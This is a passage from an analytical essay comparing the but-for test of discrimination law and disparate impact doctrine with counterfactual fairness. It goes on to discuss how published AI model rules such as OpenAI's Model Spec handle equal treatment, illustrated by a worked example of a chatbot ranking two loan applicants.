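*What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*, an essay Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman wrote before the ruling, supports the employees but argues that the but-for test can't explain why they should win. In their view, we can't change only a person's sex, because sex determines what everything else about the person means to other people. For example, a man who wears a skirt breaks a social norm that a woman in the same skirt follows. Anyone who chooses what to hold fixed is therefore relying on a prior view about which norms an employer may enforce.

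Dembroff and colleagues give some evidence of this. They observe that conservatives prefer broad comparisons for sex, under which separate showers don't count as discrimination, and narrow comparisons for race, in which only something like skin colour changes, so affirmative action does. Liberals could face the reverse charge.

They would replace the but-for test with what they call social explanation, which has three steps. First, we identify the norms and expectations a society attaches to being a man or a woman. Second, we ask whether those norms explain the employer's decision. Third, we ask whether the decision is wrongful, which requires a moral theory of which norms the law should try to change. They illustrate the second step with a father who won't let his daughter watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. Beliefs about what is suitable for children explain his decision, while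 her age in years explains little by itself.

Their approach handles some cases that the but-for test misses. In one of their examples, an employer dismisses anyone, male or female, who is emotional and caring at work, because he despises qualities he considers effeminate. Changing an employee's sex would not change the outcome, yet ideas about women explain every dismissal. A similar problem arises if an employer dismisses people who are attracted to both men and women. A bisexual man would still be attracted to both sexes if he were a woman, so the comparison that protected Bostock does not obviously protect him.

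The third step is weak because the essay doesn't defend a moral theory, so a judge who followed it would have no standard for answering the hardest question. Dembroff and colleagues would say that judges already face this question and hide it inside a counterfactual. That is true of cases like Bostock's, where the two sides agree on why the employer acted and dispute only the comparator, but less true of an ordinary case in which a woman says her manager marked her down and the manager denies it. The dispute in that case is about what happened, and a but-for test gives the court a factual question to investigate.

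Mossé and colleagues argue that even the cases that favour social explanation don't require us to give up causal explanation. They distinguish the claim that a person's membership of a group caused their treatment from the claim that the norms that make up the group caused it. The employer who despises caring employees discriminates in the second sense but not the first. Both sides can use this distinction to state their disagreement, but a court would still have to decide which sense the statute covers.

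### Treatment, impact and adjusted scores

Lawyers call the *Bostock* cases disparate treatment, which means that an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of a protected attribute. An employer can do this intentionally without ever learning the person's attribute. The Supreme Court imagined an application form with one box for anyone who is either Black or Catholic. An employer who rejects everyone who ticks it breaks the law without knowing any applicant's race or religion. Because this employer sees only a ticked box, Greiner and Rubin's proposal to study perceived race would not easily cover the case.

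Disparate impact is a separate kind of claim and needs no intention. It concerns a practice that puts one group at a disadvantage and that the employer can't justify as necessary for the job. For example, Dembroff and colleagues describe an employer who promotes only people who have never been late or missed a day. The rule disadvantages women because they do more of the work of caring for others. (On their own theory, the distinction between treatment and impact collapses, because caring is part of what it means socially to be a woman. American law keeps the two apart.)

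Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. His order did not change the statute, so employees can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves.

The 1991 Act also forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or to use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to race-norming, in which public employment offices reported how a job-seeker ranked among test-takers of the same race. Several methods of achieving counterfactual fairness make similar adjustments. The Fair Add model in the law-school experiment subtracted from each student's results the part that race and sex predicted. If everyone would have scored exactly 10 points more in one racial group than in another,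 cut-offs of 60 for the first group and 50 for the second would be counterfactually fair, but an employer who used them for a hiring test would be breaking the law.

The conflict arises because the but-for test, as courts usually apply it, starts from the applicant who arrives at the employer's door. Her record stays as it is, and only the employer's response to her sex is in question. Kusner and colleagues' definition goes back to the beginning and lets her schooling and test results change too. The red-car insurer and the Los Angeles pension fund show how the two can agree or disagree. (Title VII doesn't cover car insurance, so the second column shows only what the reasoning implies.)

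| Rule | Change the attribute, hold the record fixed | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Women pay more into the pension fund | Fails | Fails |
| Insurer prices by taste for red cars and ignores race | Passes | Fails |
| Insurer uses race to cancel its effect on taste | Fails | Passes |

In the third row, drivers of different races pay different prices even if they have the same taste in cars. The insurer can correctly say that it charges them for how they drive, but its formula also charges them for their race. An American employer in the same position would probably lose a discrimination case.

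Disparate impact is closer to counterfactual fairness, because it can apply to the insurer in the second row, whose rule makes one group pay more even though that group costs no more to insure. But disparate impact compares groups, and the natural remedy is to drop the practice or find a better one. It doesn't entitle each person to the result their counterpart would have had.

The law is stricter than counterfactual fairness in one respect. Since 1991, an employee can win by showing that sex was a "motivating factor", even if the employer would have made the same decision anyway. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite this provision against Pearl, who seems to treat the direct effect of sex as what Title VII prohibits. They consider his account incomplete at best. The admissions department that deducted a point from women would have rejected the applicant even without the deduction, but an employer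 who did the same could still be liable.

### What developers publish

Companies that build language models have begun to write rules of conduct for them. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

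The Spec's most specific guidance on equal treatment concerns the user. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an example in which a user once said "I'm a committed Democrat" and later asks about a Supreme Court decision. A good answer gives the arguments for and against the decision, instead of slanting the news towards Democrats without telling the user. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that users may get a partisan view if they ask for one, but should never have to wonder whether personalisation made their answer worse.

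That last standard is a counterfactual test because it compares the answer a user gets with the answer the same user would have got if the model had known nothing about them. Unlike a name-swap test, it allows the two answers to differ, as long as the personalised one is no worse. A woman who asks about her haemoglobin, for example, gets a better answer if the model knows her sex. In another example from the Spec, a user orders pad thai, and the model can see an old order that mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should check with the user before ordering. Two people who ask for the same dish are therefore not alike if one has an allergy, but people who ask about the same court decision are alike whatever their politics.

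These examples settle which differences matter in particular cases, and most readers will agree with them, but that also limits their usefulness. thezvi complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi noted that an earlier revision, in February 2025, changed a rule about encouraging fairness into one about upholding it. The new wording is firmer, but a model can't uphold fairness between two people without some view of which differences between them count.

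According to thezvi, Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude emphasizes character and virtue, whereas OpenAI emphasizes principles and rules of action. On discrimination, the constitution relies partly on the law. The January 2026 version requires Claude to refuse to help a business discriminate illegally against users on the basis of protected characteristics, whatever the business's instructions. Claude therefore uses a definition that legislatures and courts have worked on for decades, but that leaves questions about comparators unresolved. Because laws differ, the same ranking could be acceptable in one country and not in another.

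Published rules are a poor guide to how a model will behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI has said its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec. Audits have problems, but they are better evidence of a model's behavior.

### Two applicants for one loan

Suppose a loan officer gives a chatbot two applications and asks which applicant is the better risk. Ana has six years of credit history and Ben has eight. They are otherwise similar, except that Ana belongs to a group that local banks used to turn away. Let A be 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else. Suppose that the old refusals shortened credit histories by four years and that the bank's score depends only on the length of the history:

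H = U − 4A

score = 600 + 10H.

Ana's background variable U is 10 and Ben's is 8. There are three obvious ways to treat her group.

| Approach | Ana's score | Ben's score | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the group from the application | 660 | 680 | Ben |
| Leave it in, but require the same answer if it changes and the rest of the text does not | 660 | 680 | Ben |
| Correct for the effect of the old refusals | 700 | 680 | Ana |

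The first two approaches give the same ranking here, and neither would stop the model from marking Ana down for her address. Both also count the missing four years against her.

The third approach adds 40 points for membership of the group. If the old refusals shortened Ana's history without making her less reliable, the corrected score is also the better forecast. If they left her with less money to fall back on, she may be more likely to default, and somebody has to bear that risk. The 1991 ban covers employment tests, not loans, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants on grounds such as race and sex. If Ana's group is racial, Ben could complain that the 40 points discriminate against him.

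A sensible adviser might instead tell the loan officer that the length of a credit history partly reflects whom the banks used to refuse, and suggest asking both applicants for a record of rent payments. If the refusals had no effect on whether people paid their rent, A does not affect this feature, and the bank can use it without adjusting anybody's score. The revised Spec seems to favour this kind of answer. A passage that thezvi quotes says that a model may raise considerations a user has overlooked and help the user reflect, but should not substitute its own judgement for theirs.

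### What a causal rule would have to state

A developer might want a definite rule so that the chatbot treats Ana the same way whichever loan officer asks. If the rule defined likeness causally, the developer would have to answer four questions.

| What the rule must state | In Ana's case |
|---|---|
| The attribute and its components | Is her group a matter of ancestry alone, or also of neighbourhood and family wealth? |
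| What changes with it | By how many years did the refusals shorten her history, and did they affect her income or savings? |
| Which routes are permitted | May the bank count a lower income against her, but not a shorter history? |
| Who decides | Does a legislature, a regulator, the bank or the developer settle the first three? |

Small differences in the answers can reverse the ranking. If the refusals shortened Ana's history by only one year, her U is 7 and her corrected score is 670, so Ben ranks first. She ranks above him only if they shortened it by more than two years. No loan officer could tell from her application how many years she lost, and a developer writing a rule for banks in many countries is even less likely to know.

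Which causal routes are permitted depends on the purpose of the decision. A bank that needs its loans repaid has a reason to consider income, whatever caused it, but a public fund set up to repair the damage done by the old refusals has much less reason to do so.

The question of who decides is the most awkward for developers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which models follow the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Ana has the most to lose from the ranking, but she is none of these and gives the model no instructions. Her protection has to come from the law, the bank's own policy or whatever OpenAI has written about care for the people affected.

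### The case for judgement

Developers have good reasons not to write such a rule into a general-purpose model. The same chatbot may help with a loan and a medical question, and an attribute that is irrelevant to one can be essential to the other. A rule detailed enough for lending would be wrong almost everywhere else. In another passage that thezvi quotes, the revised Spec says more generally that a model which follows instructions only literally fails in cases that nobody fully anticipated.

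A fixed causal rule would also commit a chatbot to one side of a dispute that philosophers and courts have not settled. If the rule counted neighbourhood as part of race, the chatbot would apply that contested theory of race to millions of people. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its chain of command, saying that if it trained models to obey or refuse instructions based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

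But leaving the matter to judgement still means taking a position. A model that ranks Ben first because his score is higher has treated the effect of the old refusals as acceptable, even if nobody chose that. Judgement can also vary from one request to the next, so like cases may be treated differently. In Rozado's audit, models tended to prefer whichever candidate came first in the prompt. If the bank rejects Ana, she can challenge a written rule more easily than a judgement that the model might not repeat.

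How much this matters depends on how many people the decision affects and whether they can object. Someone who asks a chatbot to comment on one reference letter can read the answer and ignore it. A bank that uses the same model to rank 10,000 applicants is setting a policy for all of them, and they never see the prompt. The bank can answer the four questions in writing before it opens the first application, and let a regulator read them.
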